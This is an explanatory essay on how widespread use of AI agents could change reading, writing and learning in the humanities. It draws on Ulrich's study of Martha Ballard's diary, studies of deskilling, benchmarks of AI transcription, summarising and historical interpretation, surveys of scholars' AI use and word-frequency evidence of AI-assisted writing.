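# How universal use of AI agents could change reading and writing in the humanities, and the university that depends on them

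## What reading and writing do in the humanities, and what it means to delegate them

The humanities are the disciplines that study human culture and its past, including history, literature, philosophy, classics and religion. Their evidence is mostly text. Scholars read documents and books, take notes and build arguments in prose, and students learn by doing the same on a smaller scale. AI systems can now do much of that reading and writing. The most capable are AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task by themselves, such as searching an archive, opening documents, taking notes and drafting. Many scholars and students already hand parts of their work to AI. If nearly all of them handed over most of it, this would affect what is known in these disciplines and the universities that teach them, as well as the individuals themselves.

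### One historian's question

Martha Ballard, a midwife in Maine, wrote in her diary nearly every day from January 1785 to May 1812, making almost 10,000 entries (DoHistory, *Martha Ballard's Diary Online*). Earlier historians had dismissed much of the diary as trivial, but the historian Laurel Thatcher Ulrich spent eight years turning it into a book, *A Midwife's Tale* (1990). In *The Significance of Trivia* (1992), a lecture on her methods, Ulrich chose the dullest theme she could find, housework, and explained how she had got an argument out of it.

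Ulrich began by drawing up data sheets with codes for tasks such as washing, weaving, brewing and gardening. She ticked off every mention in the even-numbered years and took ordinary notes on the odd ones. When the editors of a volume on labour history asked her for an essay, she added up her ticks and found that the laundry counts made no sense. Ballard recorded four washes in June 1796, but only one in April, May and June of 1792 combined. Ulrich went back to the sources to work out who had been helping in the household between 1785 and 1800. She found that Ballard was less likely to mention the washing when somebody else was there to do it, which explained the uneven counts.

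So the laundry entries recorded who was available to work. With teenage daughters at home to milk, cook and wash, Ballard could build her practice to more than 50 deliveries a year. She lost that help when the last of them married. Ulrich argued from this that the family labour New England farms relied on was unstable, a point few historians had examined.

Some of the reading was close reading, the slow, detailed interpretation of a text's wording, form and context. In January 1796 Ballard came home from a delivery and found, she wrote, "my house up in arms". Ulrich read this idiom as a sign that Ballard saw her house as an adversary that fell into disorder whenever she left it. Ulrich admitted that she had extended the metaphor, but defended her reading by citing what she knew about how people kept house in the 1790s, how the Ballard men worked, and how seldom Ballard wrote fondly of her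 rooms. Shells and Pebbles' *Looking Over The Historian’s Shoulder* (2016) describes another case, a run of entries from April 1789 in which Ballard crosses and recrosses the river to attend what looks like one birth but is two in Ulrich's reading.

In an interview on DoHistory, a website about the diary, Ulrich said that she figured out the laundry while writing the article, and that for her "the act of writing is an act of discovery". She rewrote heavily and could spend a week on a paragraph. She also said that some of her fellow historians make a detailed outline first and then only have to get a known argument down clearly.

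In this case, finding entries, tracing helpers and interpreting a phrase were reading, while the notes, the essay and the redrafting were writing. She alternated between the two. Preparing the essay exposed a puzzle she had not seen when reading two years' worth of ticks separately, and she used it to decide what to read next. *HistoRAG* (Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann, 2026) describes a similar movement in the German historical tradition, which has distinguished since the 1850s between *Heuristik* (finding sources and sharpening the question) and interpretation. A historian may search a catalogue for "Mauer Berlin 1961" and later ask the sources something quite different, about rhetoric or changing ideas.

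### Writing as a way of finding out

Writing an essay produces something others can read, use and mark, and it is also how the writer comes to understand the subject. In *Generative AI and the Generous Historian*, the historian Budd (2026) recalls telling first-year students that writing with AI is like using a machine to lift weights, because the weights go up but no muscle grows. He has since called the remark ungenerous, because students have sound reasons to want practice with AI. But he still holds that students take history to gain knowledge and learn skills, and that AI-written text only displays knowledge.

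Note-taking has the same double character. Keith Thomas, a historian of early modern England, described in the *London Review of Books* in 2010 how he cut his notes into slips, filed them by topic in thousands of old envelopes, and emptied a fat envelope onto the table when it was time to write. As he shuffled the slips, he noticed connections and questions that sent him back to the books. After drafting, he returned to the libraries to check his footnotes and found many quotations slightly wrong or out of context.

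These are scholars' reports about themselves. Linda Flower, a scholar of rhetoric, and the psychologist John Hayes looked for firmer evidence by asking people to speak their thoughts aloud as they wrote and then analysing the transcripts. Hayes and Flower (1980), in *Writing as Problem Solving*, observed that writers pursue goals, that the processes of writing nest inside and interrupt one another, and that writing may change the goals. Their first model left out this last observation, but *A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing* (1981) included it, explaining that writers sometimes drop a major goal, or set a new one, because of what they have learned while composing. Thomson (2026), in *the process of writing*, traces the phrase "writing as thinking" partly to the 1981 paper and finds its account still apt. That account has three processes, planning, translating (putting ideas into words)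 and reviewing, and any of them can start in the middle of another, so a writer may revise a sentence before it reaches the page.

Thinking aloud captures only what writers notice in their own minds, and they notice little of how they form sentences. Flower and Hayes showed that writers' aims shift as they compose, but they didn't compare these writers with people who received a finished draft, so their work leaves open how much understanding a person loses by skipping composition. Not all writing works this way, either. Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter, two education researchers, found in the 1980s that children mostly write down what they already know, roughly as it comes to mind, while skilled adults rework their knowledge to fit a problem. A student who writes as children do might lose little understanding by handing over a single page, but she might lose a chance to learn to write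 as skilled adults do.

### The same question, put to a chatbot and to an agent

Delegation here means handing a task such as reading, summarising or drafting to an AI system and using the result. How much a person hands over depends on the kind of system. In Generative History's *The Agents Are Waking Up* (2026), the historian Mark Humphries distinguishes chatbots, which answer questions one at a time, from agents, which plan a series of steps, act, look at the results, revise the plan and continue until the task is done. Agents can do this because software around the model, which developers call a harness, lets them open files, browse the web or run code.

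Suppose a student wants to know why Ballard's diary mentions laundry more in some periods than in others. She asks a chatbot and gets back a paragraph, perhaps about the seasons or Ballard's health. To test that answer, she has to open the online diary, search for washing, copy the entries into the chat and ask again. The search tool matches words and the entries aren't labeled by theme, so she must also think of Ballard's spellings, such as "washt". The student herself notices that there seem to be few washing entries for 1792, and she decides what to ask next.

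Given the same question, an agent could find the transcription, try the spellings, count the entries by month, note the gap, search for the names of helpers and draft a memo with dates. The student would not return to the problem until the memo arrived. (Ulrich's answer has been in print for decades, so either system might just repeat it.) In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, Humphries (2026) reported that OpenAI's newest model could research open questions from end to end, forming hypotheses as it went. His case was an anonymous album at Yale. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) adds that the model found a reference to a 162-page diary, which then supplied evidence of who had made the drawings. Some readers objected that the example was not representative of what historians do, as Humphries (2026) acknowledged in *The Implications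 of Fast History*.

People can supervise an agent while it works. Hufe, Griesshaber and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos*, built one that extracts data from scanned sources and stops so that the historian can confirm the page range, compare sample results with the original scan and approve the full run. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann warn that without such stops, an AI system can hide the decisions that make up scholarship, such as which sources count as relevant.

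Two historians describe errors that a reader of AI output could miss. In *The Presence of Absence*, Waddington (2026) asked ChatGPT when the Nazi children's book *Der Giftpilz* appeared, and the answer named the publisher as the author. After she corrected it, ChatGPT pointed her to an entry in Goebbels' diary, which she checked and found to be real, but a later session produced the false claim that no such entry existed. She caught the errors because she already knew the material. Sanjurjo (2026), in *The Machine's Silences*, has spent a year reading the registers of a colonial prison in Havana with an AI model. He finds it fast and mostly accurate, but it typically errs by leaving something out, such as a note in the margin, a second offence, or the line recording a prisoner's death. These omissions are harder to catch than invented details, because checking what the model wrote against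 the page won't necessarily reveal what it left out. Ulrich's laundry argument depended on noticing this kind of absence, because she had to explain the weeks in which Ballard wrote nothing about washing.

### Offloading, deskilling and the skill nobody learned

Getting help with thinking is old and mostly harmless. In *Cognitive Offloading*, the psychologists Risko and Gilbert (2016) define the term as physical action that changes the information processing a task requires, to reduce the mental demand. Setting a phone reminder and tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture are both examples. Writers on AI now use the term for any outside aid that reduces mental work. That includes Thomas's envelopes and writing itself, which Plato complained would weaken memory.

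An aid becomes a concern when it replaces the practice a skill needs. Deskilling is the loss of an existing skill because a tool now does the work. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, stress that this loss is gradual and partial, and cite a study in which doctors became worse at colonoscopy after continuous exposure to an AI aid. People can also fail to acquire a skill in the first place because a tool did the practice tasks. Their example is a study of 52 novice software engineers, in which those with AI assistance ended up weaker at understanding, reading and debugging code.

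An agent that drafts a literature review may do little harm to a professor who has written three books, just as a calculator does little harm to adults who already know arithmetic, but a first-year student has no earlier skill to fall back on.

How people use AI also matters. In tutoring use, which some studies call augmentation, a person asks AI to explain, question or criticise but still does the reading and writing. A student might write her own paragraph on Ballard's "house up in arms" and ask for the strongest objection to it. In outsourcing use, or automation, she asks AI to write the paragraph. She may do both in one evening. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite research on students that draws a similar distinction between constructive and procedural use and finds that the two affect learning differently.

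### How researchers measure the effects

Surveys alone cannot show whether AI changes what people can do. One survey of more than 600 people, which Chalkidis and Søgaard cite, linked dependence on AI tools with weaker critical thinking. The tools may have weakened it, or people who dislike demanding thought may turn to AI more readily. A randomised experiment can separate these explanations because it randomly assigns people to work with or without AI. The two groups then differ at the start only by chance, and these differences tend to be smaller in larger groups. If the groups differ clearly at the end, AI is the likely cause.

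A study's results also depend on what the researchers test. An essay written with AI shows what the student and the tool can do together, so to measure what students learned, researchers test everyone without AI after a period of work with or without it. AI use can improve the first result and worsen the second. In a trial with almost 1,000 consultants, also described in *Brainrot*, those with AI did better on data-science tasks and worse on technical questions about the skills involved.

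Because studies use different tests, researchers often report effects in standard deviations. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores are spread. To calculate it, researchers square each score's distance from the average, average the squares, and take the square root. Four essays with marks of 50, 50, 70 and 70 have an average of 60 and an SD of 10. If a group with AI scores 5 points lower than a group without it, the effect is half an SD. When scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the weaker group then scores below about 69 per cent of the other group. With a gap of 0.2 SD, the figure is about 58 per cent. On a test with twice the spread, the same 5 points would be a quarter of an SD, so a large effect in SDs can come from a group of very similar students as well as from a powerful cause.

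### When nearly everyone delegates

Even a perfect experiment of this kind compares people whose surroundings stay the same. The teachers, the libraries and the scholars who wrote the set books do not change because 50 students used an agent. Under universal adoption, nearly all students, teachers and scholars delegate, so the surroundings change too. A single historian who delegates her reading can rely on colleagues who still know the sources to notice a wrong author or a missing death. Waddington observes that such failures are visible only to the people who need the tool least. Those people got their knowledge by reading, and if nobody reads that way, it is not clear how the next generation would gain it.

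Smaller shifts of this kind have already happened. Thomas conceded that, with searchable databases, a moderately diligent student could collect in a morning much of what had taken him a lifetime. He expected such students to be less sensitive to context and to make fewer chance discoveries. Once everyone searches by keyword, fewer people would notice what the method misses.

In *A Perishable Ability*, the linguist Cunha (2025) asks whether a society could stop writing altogether. This may have happened once in Greece. Scribes in the Mycenaean palaces kept their accounts in a script called Linear B, and after the palaces fell around 1200 BCE, writing disappeared from the Aegean until the Greeks adopted the alphabet centuries later. The parallel with AI is loose, because only a small group of administrators had ever written Linear B, and they stopped when the institutions that needed records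 collapsed, whereas AI would leave the world with more text than ever. Cunha's more useful suggestion is that people could still be able to read but rarely write anything themselves.

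## Tests of AI systems on the work of humanities scholars

Researchers have tested AI systems on most of the tasks in a project like Ulrich's: reading old handwriting, finding sources and scholarship, sorting and labelling material, summarising what others have written, interpreting evidence and drafting an article. The results vary widely by task and, within a task, by kind of document. They also become outdated quickly. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) gives release dates of 9 June 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 9 July for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Humphries used on the Yale album. Most of the tests below used models from 2025 or early 2026. Current models would almost certainly succeed where those did, and may also succeed where they failed.

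### Reading handwriting and old print

Researchers usually measure a transcription by its character error rate, which is the number of characters someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the machine's text, divided by the length of the correct version. Reading Ballard's "washt" as "wash" is one error in five characters, or 20 per cent. The word error rate does the same with whole words and is much higher, because one wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error.

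English manuscripts of Ballard's period are fairly easy to transcribe. *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found character error rates of 5 to 7 per cent on manuscripts from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Error rates are higher on harder material. On *METATR* (2026), a benchmark that mixes documents in many languages, the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had error rates of 17.6 per cent on print and 28.5 per cent on handwriting. For medieval Arabic scientific manuscripts, *ATHAAR* (2026) reports character error rates of 16 to 22 per cent for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. The word error rate was three to four times as high, since a single misplaced dot can change an Arabic word. A scholar could use such a transcription to find a passage, but not to quote it.

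*Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) reports that its team found no model that could read its court rolls in October 2023. In December 2025 GPT-5.1 still could not. Gemini 3 Pro transcribed three cases acceptably (fewer than 30 per cent of words wrong), returned nothing for two, and for nine returned text that appears nowhere in the manuscript. The team's own purpose-built model did at least as well on the three cases that Gemini transcribed acceptably. Scholars elsewhere are also training small models on their own material. Princeton University's *AI and the humanities* (2026) describes one for medieval fragments and others for premodern Chinese books. Such training may not carry over to other material, though. In *ATHAAR*, a model specialised in historical documents had error rates of up to 120 per cent. The rate could exceed 100 per cent because the model kept producing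 text after it should have stopped.

*Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (Griesshaber and Streb, 2025) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with research assistants at transcribing 41 pages of German patent registers from 1877 to 1918. The model's text was closer to a perfect transcription than the assistants' on 27 pages. The model also made up part of the title of patent 7763. The invented words read like a title, so a check for garbled text would not have caught them.

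### Turning sources into data

Griesshaber is also one of the makers of Chronos, the agent that stops for a historian's approval. Its extraction tool works in four steps. It first finds the relevant pages, either from the table of contents or by opening a page in the middle, judging whether the section lies before or after it, and repeating the search in that half. It then looks for the source's key to abbreviations, writes instructions for extracting each entry, tests them on a random page and revises them until the historian is satisfied. After showing the historian the final instructions and an estimate of the cost, it runs them on every page. Finally, it merges the results into one table that records the page each row came from.

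Hufe and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 directing the work and Gemini 3.1 Pro reading the pages. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of true entries that the system found with the share of its reported entries that were real. F1 was above 0.99 on the patent registers and on French trade directories. The system missed 32 of 10,128 entries, and most of the 144 extra entries it reported in the directories were real ones that the human annotators had overlooked. On American newspapers, F1 fell to 0.70. The system found 305 of 506 articles and headlines and reported 65 that did not match any. It read the words of the matched articles accurately, but had trouble following the layout of columns, advertisements and articles that continued elsewhere on the page. It also failed on nearly all the small symbols that marked a person's title in the French directories.

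The researchers accepted every step automatically during these runs, so the scores reflect the agent working almost alone, following instructions they had developed with it beforehand on a separate document. They still argue for keeping a historian involved, because extracting knowledge from a source is already interpretation, because an agent has no single number for judging whether a historical argument has improved, and because invented or missing records would corrupt anything later built on the dataset. The newspaper result supports the last point, since a historian counting articles on a topic would have missed a third of them with no sign of the gap in the table.

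*AI Historian* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for working out when events happened in the *Shiji*, a history of China completed around 94 BCE. The *Shiji* spreads one event over the biographies of several people, often without dates, so a historian has to notice that two chapters describe the same retreat and use a date in one to place the other. Nine agents divide the work. Four analyze single sentences, identifying people, time expressions, the sentence's function and any flashbacks. Three more group the sentences into blocks that share a time, fill in incomplete dates and put the blocks in order. Another agent checks whether blocks from different biographies concern the same event. The last agent uses one block to narrow the dates of the other only if the evidence is good enough, and the system sends doubtful links to a person.

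The test covered 244 sentences in six cases. Each score was the number of months shared by the answer and the experts' dating, divided by the number of months included in at least one of them. An answer of March to June for an event of January to April would score two out of six, or 33 per cent. AI Historian scored 86.2 per cent in 14 minutes, people working unaided scored 81.3 per cent in 92 minutes, and a model asked directly for the dates scored 17.1 per cent. Lu and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and the nine-agent procedure far outscored direct questioning with every model. Claude Opus 5 did best, at 90.7 per cent. Dividing the work into small checkable steps thus mattered more than the choice of model. On the hardest cases, which needed two biographies, AI Historian scored 71.2 per cent and people scored 67.1 per cent.

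These figures are for text that has already been translated. Lu and colleagues used modern Chinese versions to test the dating procedure by itself, because models understand Classical Chinese less well. They keep a historian in charge because putting two passages side by side does not show that one event caused the other. Their example is the defeat at Pengcheng, after which the future emperor Liu Bang escaped with a few dozen horsemen and soon had an army again. One chapter describes him collecting stragglers, while another describes his administrator Xiao He sending soldiers and grain from the rear. The system brings the passages together, and the historian has to work out how the two efforts combined.

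### Finding scholarship

Early chatbots were notorious for inventing references, some of which have got into published papers. In a controlled comparison in physics, *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) examined 641 references that models from mid-2025 had supplied and a human expert had not. Only 22 cited papers that did not exist, but 408 had at least one wrong detail, such as the year or the journal. When the researchers ran the later ChatGPT Pro 5.5 on one of the projects, all the details in the new references were correct.

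Yet only 4 of its 44 references were also on the expert's list. The researchers suspect that the models follow keywords more closely than people do. The other 40 papers may have been useful or irrelevant, and checking that they exist does not show which. A historian who delegates the search would face the same uncertainty, and probably more of it, because books on the same subject can share very little vocabulary.

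### Labelling large bodies of text

Some questions about culture need thousands of small judgements, such as whether each of 20,000 book reviews praises the novel. In *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn*, Karjus (2026) explains how models can make them. The researcher first decides what counts as one item and writes a coding scheme that defines each label, with examples and borderline cases. A review may admire a book's style and deplore its politics, so style and politics should have separate labels. A program then sends each item to the model separately with the same instructions, so that one judgement does not influence the next, as it could in an ordinary chatbot conversation. The researcher analyses the labels statistically, just as if students had assigned them. Karjus cites comparisons in which models cut labelling time roughly tenfold,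 though the time saved depends on how much checking remains.

The main way to check a model's labels is to compare them with experts' labels on a sample. The rate of agreement can mislead. Suppose an expert and a model each call 90 per cent of 1,000 reviews neutral and disagree on 100. They agree on 900, but two coders assigning labels at random in those proportions would disagree on only about 180. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure, is one minus the actual disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Here it is about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

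Researchers can also use several models as a panel, but Karjus warns that different companies' models make some of the same mistakes. If they all label an ironic review as praise, their agreement doesn't show that the label is right. He recommends checking accuracy separately for each period, genre or language that a study compares. A model that labels modern reviews more accurately than Victorian ones could produce a trend that never happened. When experts disagree for good reasons, he would keep their different labels instead of forcing a majority verdict. He would also account for uncertainty in the labels in the final statistics. He doesn't regard a study without outside validation as worthless, and compares it to a dataset labelled by a single expert, which many disciplines accept.

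### Summarising scholarship

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific and medical texts they summarised. They looked for three ways a summary can widen a claim: dropping the numbers and speaking of a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"), stating a past result as a present-tense truth, or turning a finding into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a claim of this kind, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80.

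The researchers also compared AI summaries of full medical articles with summaries by human experts. The odds that an AI summary contained a broad claim were 4.85 times those for a human one. (If a quarter of the human summaries had contained such claims, about 62 per cent of the AI summaries would have.) Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but the Claude models hardly widened claims at all. Peters and Chin-Yee counted departures from the original without asking whether the evidence would have supported the wider claim, as it sometimes does. Their later paper, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025), reports that laypeople, scientists and models interpret such unquantified statements differently.

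*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of newer models' summaries. It covered GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, on material that included news, science and European law. Annotators who did not know who or what had written each summary ranked the human one above a given model's in 66 to 90 per cent of comparisons. They rated the human summaries more informative and more faithful, but found GPT's and Claude's more coherent. The models also kept closer to the order of the original, whereas people rearranged the content to suit the story or argument.

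Earlier studies found that models' summaries contained fewer errors than people's. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which treated anything absent from the source as false, though human writers often add true background. When they checked claims against outside knowledge, the human summaries did slightly better. *Faithful by Design* (2026), a smaller study, again found that unsupported claims were the main fault in clinical-trial summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, though only one person scored its sample of 51.

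These tests did not include books or articles in the humanities, where the important qualifications are seldom numerical. Ulrich's claim about washing holds for one midwife's diary and depends on who was living in the house. A summary that generalized it to how New England women recorded housework would make the kind of error that Peters and Chin-Yee counted, and a reader who did not know the diary would find it harder to detect. Reordering also matters more in the humanities, because a scholar reviewing ten books on a subject needs to arrange them by what they disagree about.

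### Interpreting: the imperial-examination benchmark

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) presents a test of historical skill about the examinations that Chinese governments used to choose officials for about 1,300 years. Six historians, using 125 reference works, wrote 400 questions and a marking scheme for each, with 10,891 criteria in all. The researchers tried using models to help write the reference answers, but stopped because the models misunderstood terms and supplied the wrong subjects for Classical Chinese sentences, which often leave them out.

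One question asks for a definition of *zhujuan*, literally "vermilion script". The historians' answer explains that, from the early eleventh century, officials hid the candidate's name and scribes copied the paper in red ink, so that examiners marked only the copy. An answer earns three points for saying that the purpose was to prevent favouritism and three for explaining that the scribes worked from the candidate's own ink version. It loses three points if it forces modern social theory on the subject. The score is the points gained minus the points lost, as a percentage of the points available. A short, correct definition can therefore score very low. If the criteria for a question were worth 50 points, an answer that met just these two and had no faults would score 12%.

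Eighteen models took the test. None reached 30 on the questions that asked for definitions, facts or reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro and the Chinese model Qwen3-235B came close, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13 and GPT-5.2 scored 11. Scores depended on the wording of the request, too. Claude's doubled to 26 when the prompt told it to analyse what happened, why, when, where, how and to whom. The share of criteria that models met differed greatly between abilities:

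| Ability | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Best of the 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining a concept | 47% | 26% | 51% |
| Organising facts | 26% | 10% | 26% |
| Comparing periods | 34% | 9% | 34% |
| Reasoning from evidence | 27% | 17% | 38% |
| Overall evaluation | 49% | 28% | 49% |
| Bringing together scholars' views | 12% | 6% | 23% |
| Academic expression | 18% | 27% | 45% |
| Classical essay form | 100% | 98% | 100% |
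| Writing as a candidate of the period | 87% | 78% | 91% |

The last two rows come from a separate task, in which a model had to write a formal essay as a candidate under the Qing dynasty, avoiding the characters in emperors' names. The models did well, though breaking the naming rules could lose them 60 points. They did far worse at relating historians' views to one another. Some also confused dynasties, for instance by equating the "metropolitan examination" of later centuries with a differently named stage in earlier ones.

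About 20 history professors and doctoral students answered some of the questions as well. Working from memory, they averaged 29, while Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-235B scored 34. Historians who could consult books averaged 61, but the models had no books to consult. The researchers also tried giving the models passages from Chinese Wikipedia, which on average helped less than asking them to answer as a historian would. An agent able to search archives and journals would be a fairer comparison with historians using books, but the benchmark did not include one.

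The marking adds some doubt about the results. An AI model, DeepSeek-R1, applied the criteria after a trial on 50 answers, in which its marks had a correlation of 0.77 with those of historians. That is close enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but small differences in score mean little. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the 18 models tested, so it marked its own answers.

Even perfect marking would leave out much of what historians value in an interpretation. The researchers discarded questions that were too subjective or contested to have stable criteria, and these are often the ones historians write books about. One marking scheme gives five points for mentioning the historian Naitō Konan's theory that the examinations changed fundamentally between the Tang and Song dynasties, but it does not test whether a candidate can decide if Naitō was right. A marking scheme also cannot give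 credit for a good answer that its makers had not thought of. If historians had written criteria for explaining Ballard's laundry entries before Ulrich's article, they might have listed the seasons and Ballard's health, and Ulrich's explanation would have scored nothing.

Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) explain the difficulty more generally in *Computational Hermeneutics*. They argue that meaning depends on context, that several readings of a text can be valid at once, and that ambiguity can be part of a work's value, so a test that scores closeness to one right answer is unsuited to interpretation. They think AI systems already interpret in their own way, and that evaluations should involve people, be run repeatedly and take account of the setting in which someone uses the output. Such evaluations would suit interpretation better, but would lose the easy ranking that lets researchers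 compare 18 models at once. They would also leave open whether a machine's interpretation is worth having, which scholars dispute on other grounds.

### Drafting an article

Models can alter an argument even when the author wants help only with the prose. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that they made large changes to the meaning of people's essays when asked to edit them. Agents can now produce the whole article. At workshops for academics, Karjus asks the audience for a research question, gives it to an agent such as OpenAI's Codex, and carries on with his lecture. The agent usually finishes in less than an hour. It designs a study, collects and labels data, runs the statistics, draws the figures and writes the manuscript. It picks a journal, applies the journal's template and writes the cover letter. It simulates a review panel from public information about the editors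 and scholars likely to review the paper, and revises the draft to meet the panel's objections. It uploads everything to the submission system without submitting it, and sets up a task to watch Karjus's inbox for the decision.

Karjus is sure that a highly selective journal would reject the result and that some low-impact journal would eventually accept it. He offers the demonstration as an anecdote, without scores from reviewers. It concerns research with data and statistics, where an agent can run the analysis and see whether it works, which it can't do for an essay on Ballard's "house up in arms." Even in research with data, human researchers were better than a lightly supervised agent at reproducing published results, according to a recent evaluation that Karjus cites.

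Karjus also had Codex, running GPT-5.5, write the first draft of the chapter that describes the demonstration. He then revised it substantially, using the newer GPT-6 mainly as a thesaurus and spellchecker.

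## How far scholars already delegate: surveys and traces in published papers

Karjus's agent goes from a research question to a journal's submission page in under an hour. Few humanities scholars seem to work like that yet, though the evidence is thin. It comes from surveys of scholars, which people with strong views on AI may be the most likely to answer, and from word counts of published papers, most of which are in medicine and the sciences.

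### What scholars report

Digital humanists, who study culture with computational methods, are the humanities scholars one would expect to take up AI first. *A dancing bear, a colleague, or a sharpened toolbox?* (Ma, Dedema and Cox, 2024) surveyed them in February and March 2024 through mailing lists and social media. Of the 151 people who responded, 76 completed the survey, and 59 of these called themselves digital humanists. Of the 59, 37 (63 per cent) had used generative AI in their research. The sample was small and self-selected, so it is weak evidence about digital humanists in general and even weaker evidence about historians who never use computational methods.

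The most common use of AI among the 37 was brainstorming research questions and ideas (62 per cent). Fifteen saw a benefit in having AI summarise other people's research to save reading time, while only five said it helped them write manuscripts faster. So in early 2024 these scholars were readier to delegate reading than writing.

The researchers also interviewed 15 of the users. One was working with about five million pages of Dutch East India Company records, where a search might return 30 documents totalling 600 pages of old Dutch. If a model summarised them and picked out the most relevant, the historian might need to read only three of them. This would save much time, but a poor summary would exclude a document before the historian had judged it, and the historian could not tell from the remaining three that it was missing. Another interviewee, the director of a history programme, thought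 that "going through these processes makes you a better researcher", and feared that if everybody used AI, it would end up summarising what everybody else had done.

Scholars of language and literature were more reluctant. The Modern Language Association's *Report on 2025 MLA Generative AI Initiatives Survey* covers 637 responses from the spring of 2025. Of those who answered the question about their own use, 50.55 per cent did not use AI at all, about 31 per cent used it for personal purposes, 20 per cent for administrative tasks and roughly 15 per cent for research. The survey asked members what the association's AI task forces should do, which may have drawn people worried about the technology. Some 90 per cent wanted the association to promote the continuing value of human reading and writing. The question about use also did not distinguish a scholar who had once asked for a book recommendation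 from one who had AI summarise everything she cited.

The best evidence on agents comes from the social sciences. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative researchers in February and March 2026. It found that 81 per cent had tried generative AI in their research, but only 20 per cent used a coding agent (which writes and runs analysis code by itself) more than once a week. The share using one that often was 39 per cent among economists and 4 per cent among education researchers. Only a third of those who used AI had ever drafted prose with it.

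The respondents were probably keener on AI than their colleagues, because Anthropic, which makes the most popular of these agents, recruited them for a study that offered free accounts. But the survey missed people who used agents through ordinary desktop apps, because it counted only agents that run from a computer's command line. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) summarises a survey of 322 public-policy researchers in April and May 2026 that found a similar gap. In the past year, 84 per cent had used a general AI assistant and 29 per cent an AI coding tool.

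The differences between disciplines suggest that agents spread fastest where people already write code. If so, most humanities scholars would adopt them late. That could change quickly, because scholars do not need to program to use an agent that can search an archive's website, as GPT-6.2 Astra did for Humphries.

Many people outside the university also use AI to learn history. In *How Often Does the Public Use AI for Humanities Tasks?*, Fuqua and Townsend report a January 2026 poll of 1,144 American adults from a representative panel, though only 31 per cent of those invited took part. Of the respondents, 46 per cent had used AI to learn about the history of a subject, and 19 per cent did so at least weekly. For other tasks, 44 per cent had used it to revise their own writing and 34 per cent to summarise a longer text or book. Regular use for writing, revising and summarising was about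 twice as common among people with a bachelor's degree as among those without one.

### Disclosure

Scholars could settle much of this uncertainty by stating in each article how they used AI. Most publishers ask them to do so if AI generated content, but not if it only corrected the language. For *Disclosing Generative AI Use in Digital Humanities Research*, Ma, Zhang and Wisnicki (2025) surveyed 99 digital humanists between February and May 2025. Of these, 63 thought disclosure was necessary, but only 28 had ever disclosed AI use, 20 of them just once or twice. Some of the others may have had nothing to disclose. In every field except computer science, respondents thought that writing and rewriting were the uses that most needed to be disclosed.

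Scholars have a reason not to disclose that they use AI. The same paper cites experiments in news, business and health care in which people rated work lower, or trusted it less, once they knew that AI had contributed. Scholars who disclosed their use would then be at a disadvantage to those who didn't, which may be why most respondents wanted publishers and universities to set the rules. In the public-policy survey, 91 per cent wanted clearer standards.

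### How word counts reveal AI-assisted writing

Because authors so seldom disclose their use, researchers look for it in the prose. Language models favour certain words, and these words have become much more common since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, tracked 80 of them through 1.25 million articles from one publisher, MDPI. For each word they worked out the share of articles that contained it at least once in 2021, before ChatGPT (p2021), and in 2025 (p2025). They then calculated

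(p2025 − p2021) / p2025

The share of articles containing "underscores" rose from 0.8 per cent to 22.8 per cent by 2025. If AI caused the whole increase, about 96 per cent of the 2025 articles with the word had it because of AI. That does not mean AI wrote those articles, since an author may have written every argument herself and used a chatbot only to polish one paragraph or translate the text from Korean.

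Other words show how much depends on the assumption:

| Word | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | Formula, 2021 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| underscores | 0.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% | 0.97 |
| enhance | 28.1% | 52.1% | 65.3% | 0.57 |
| intricate | 1.7% | 13.5% | 10.7% | 0.84 |
| delve | 0.5% | 4.9% | 2.1% | 0.78 |
| thus | 58.6% | 56.5% | 52.8% | −0.11 |

"Enhance" gained more articles than "underscores" but scores lower, because many authors already used it. "Thus" became rarer, so the formula gives a negative number, which can't be a probability. The score for "delve" would have been about 0.90 in 2024 and fell to 0.78 in 2025. That fall would suggest that scholars used AI less in 2025, which other evidence contradicts. Thirty of the 80 words became less common that year.

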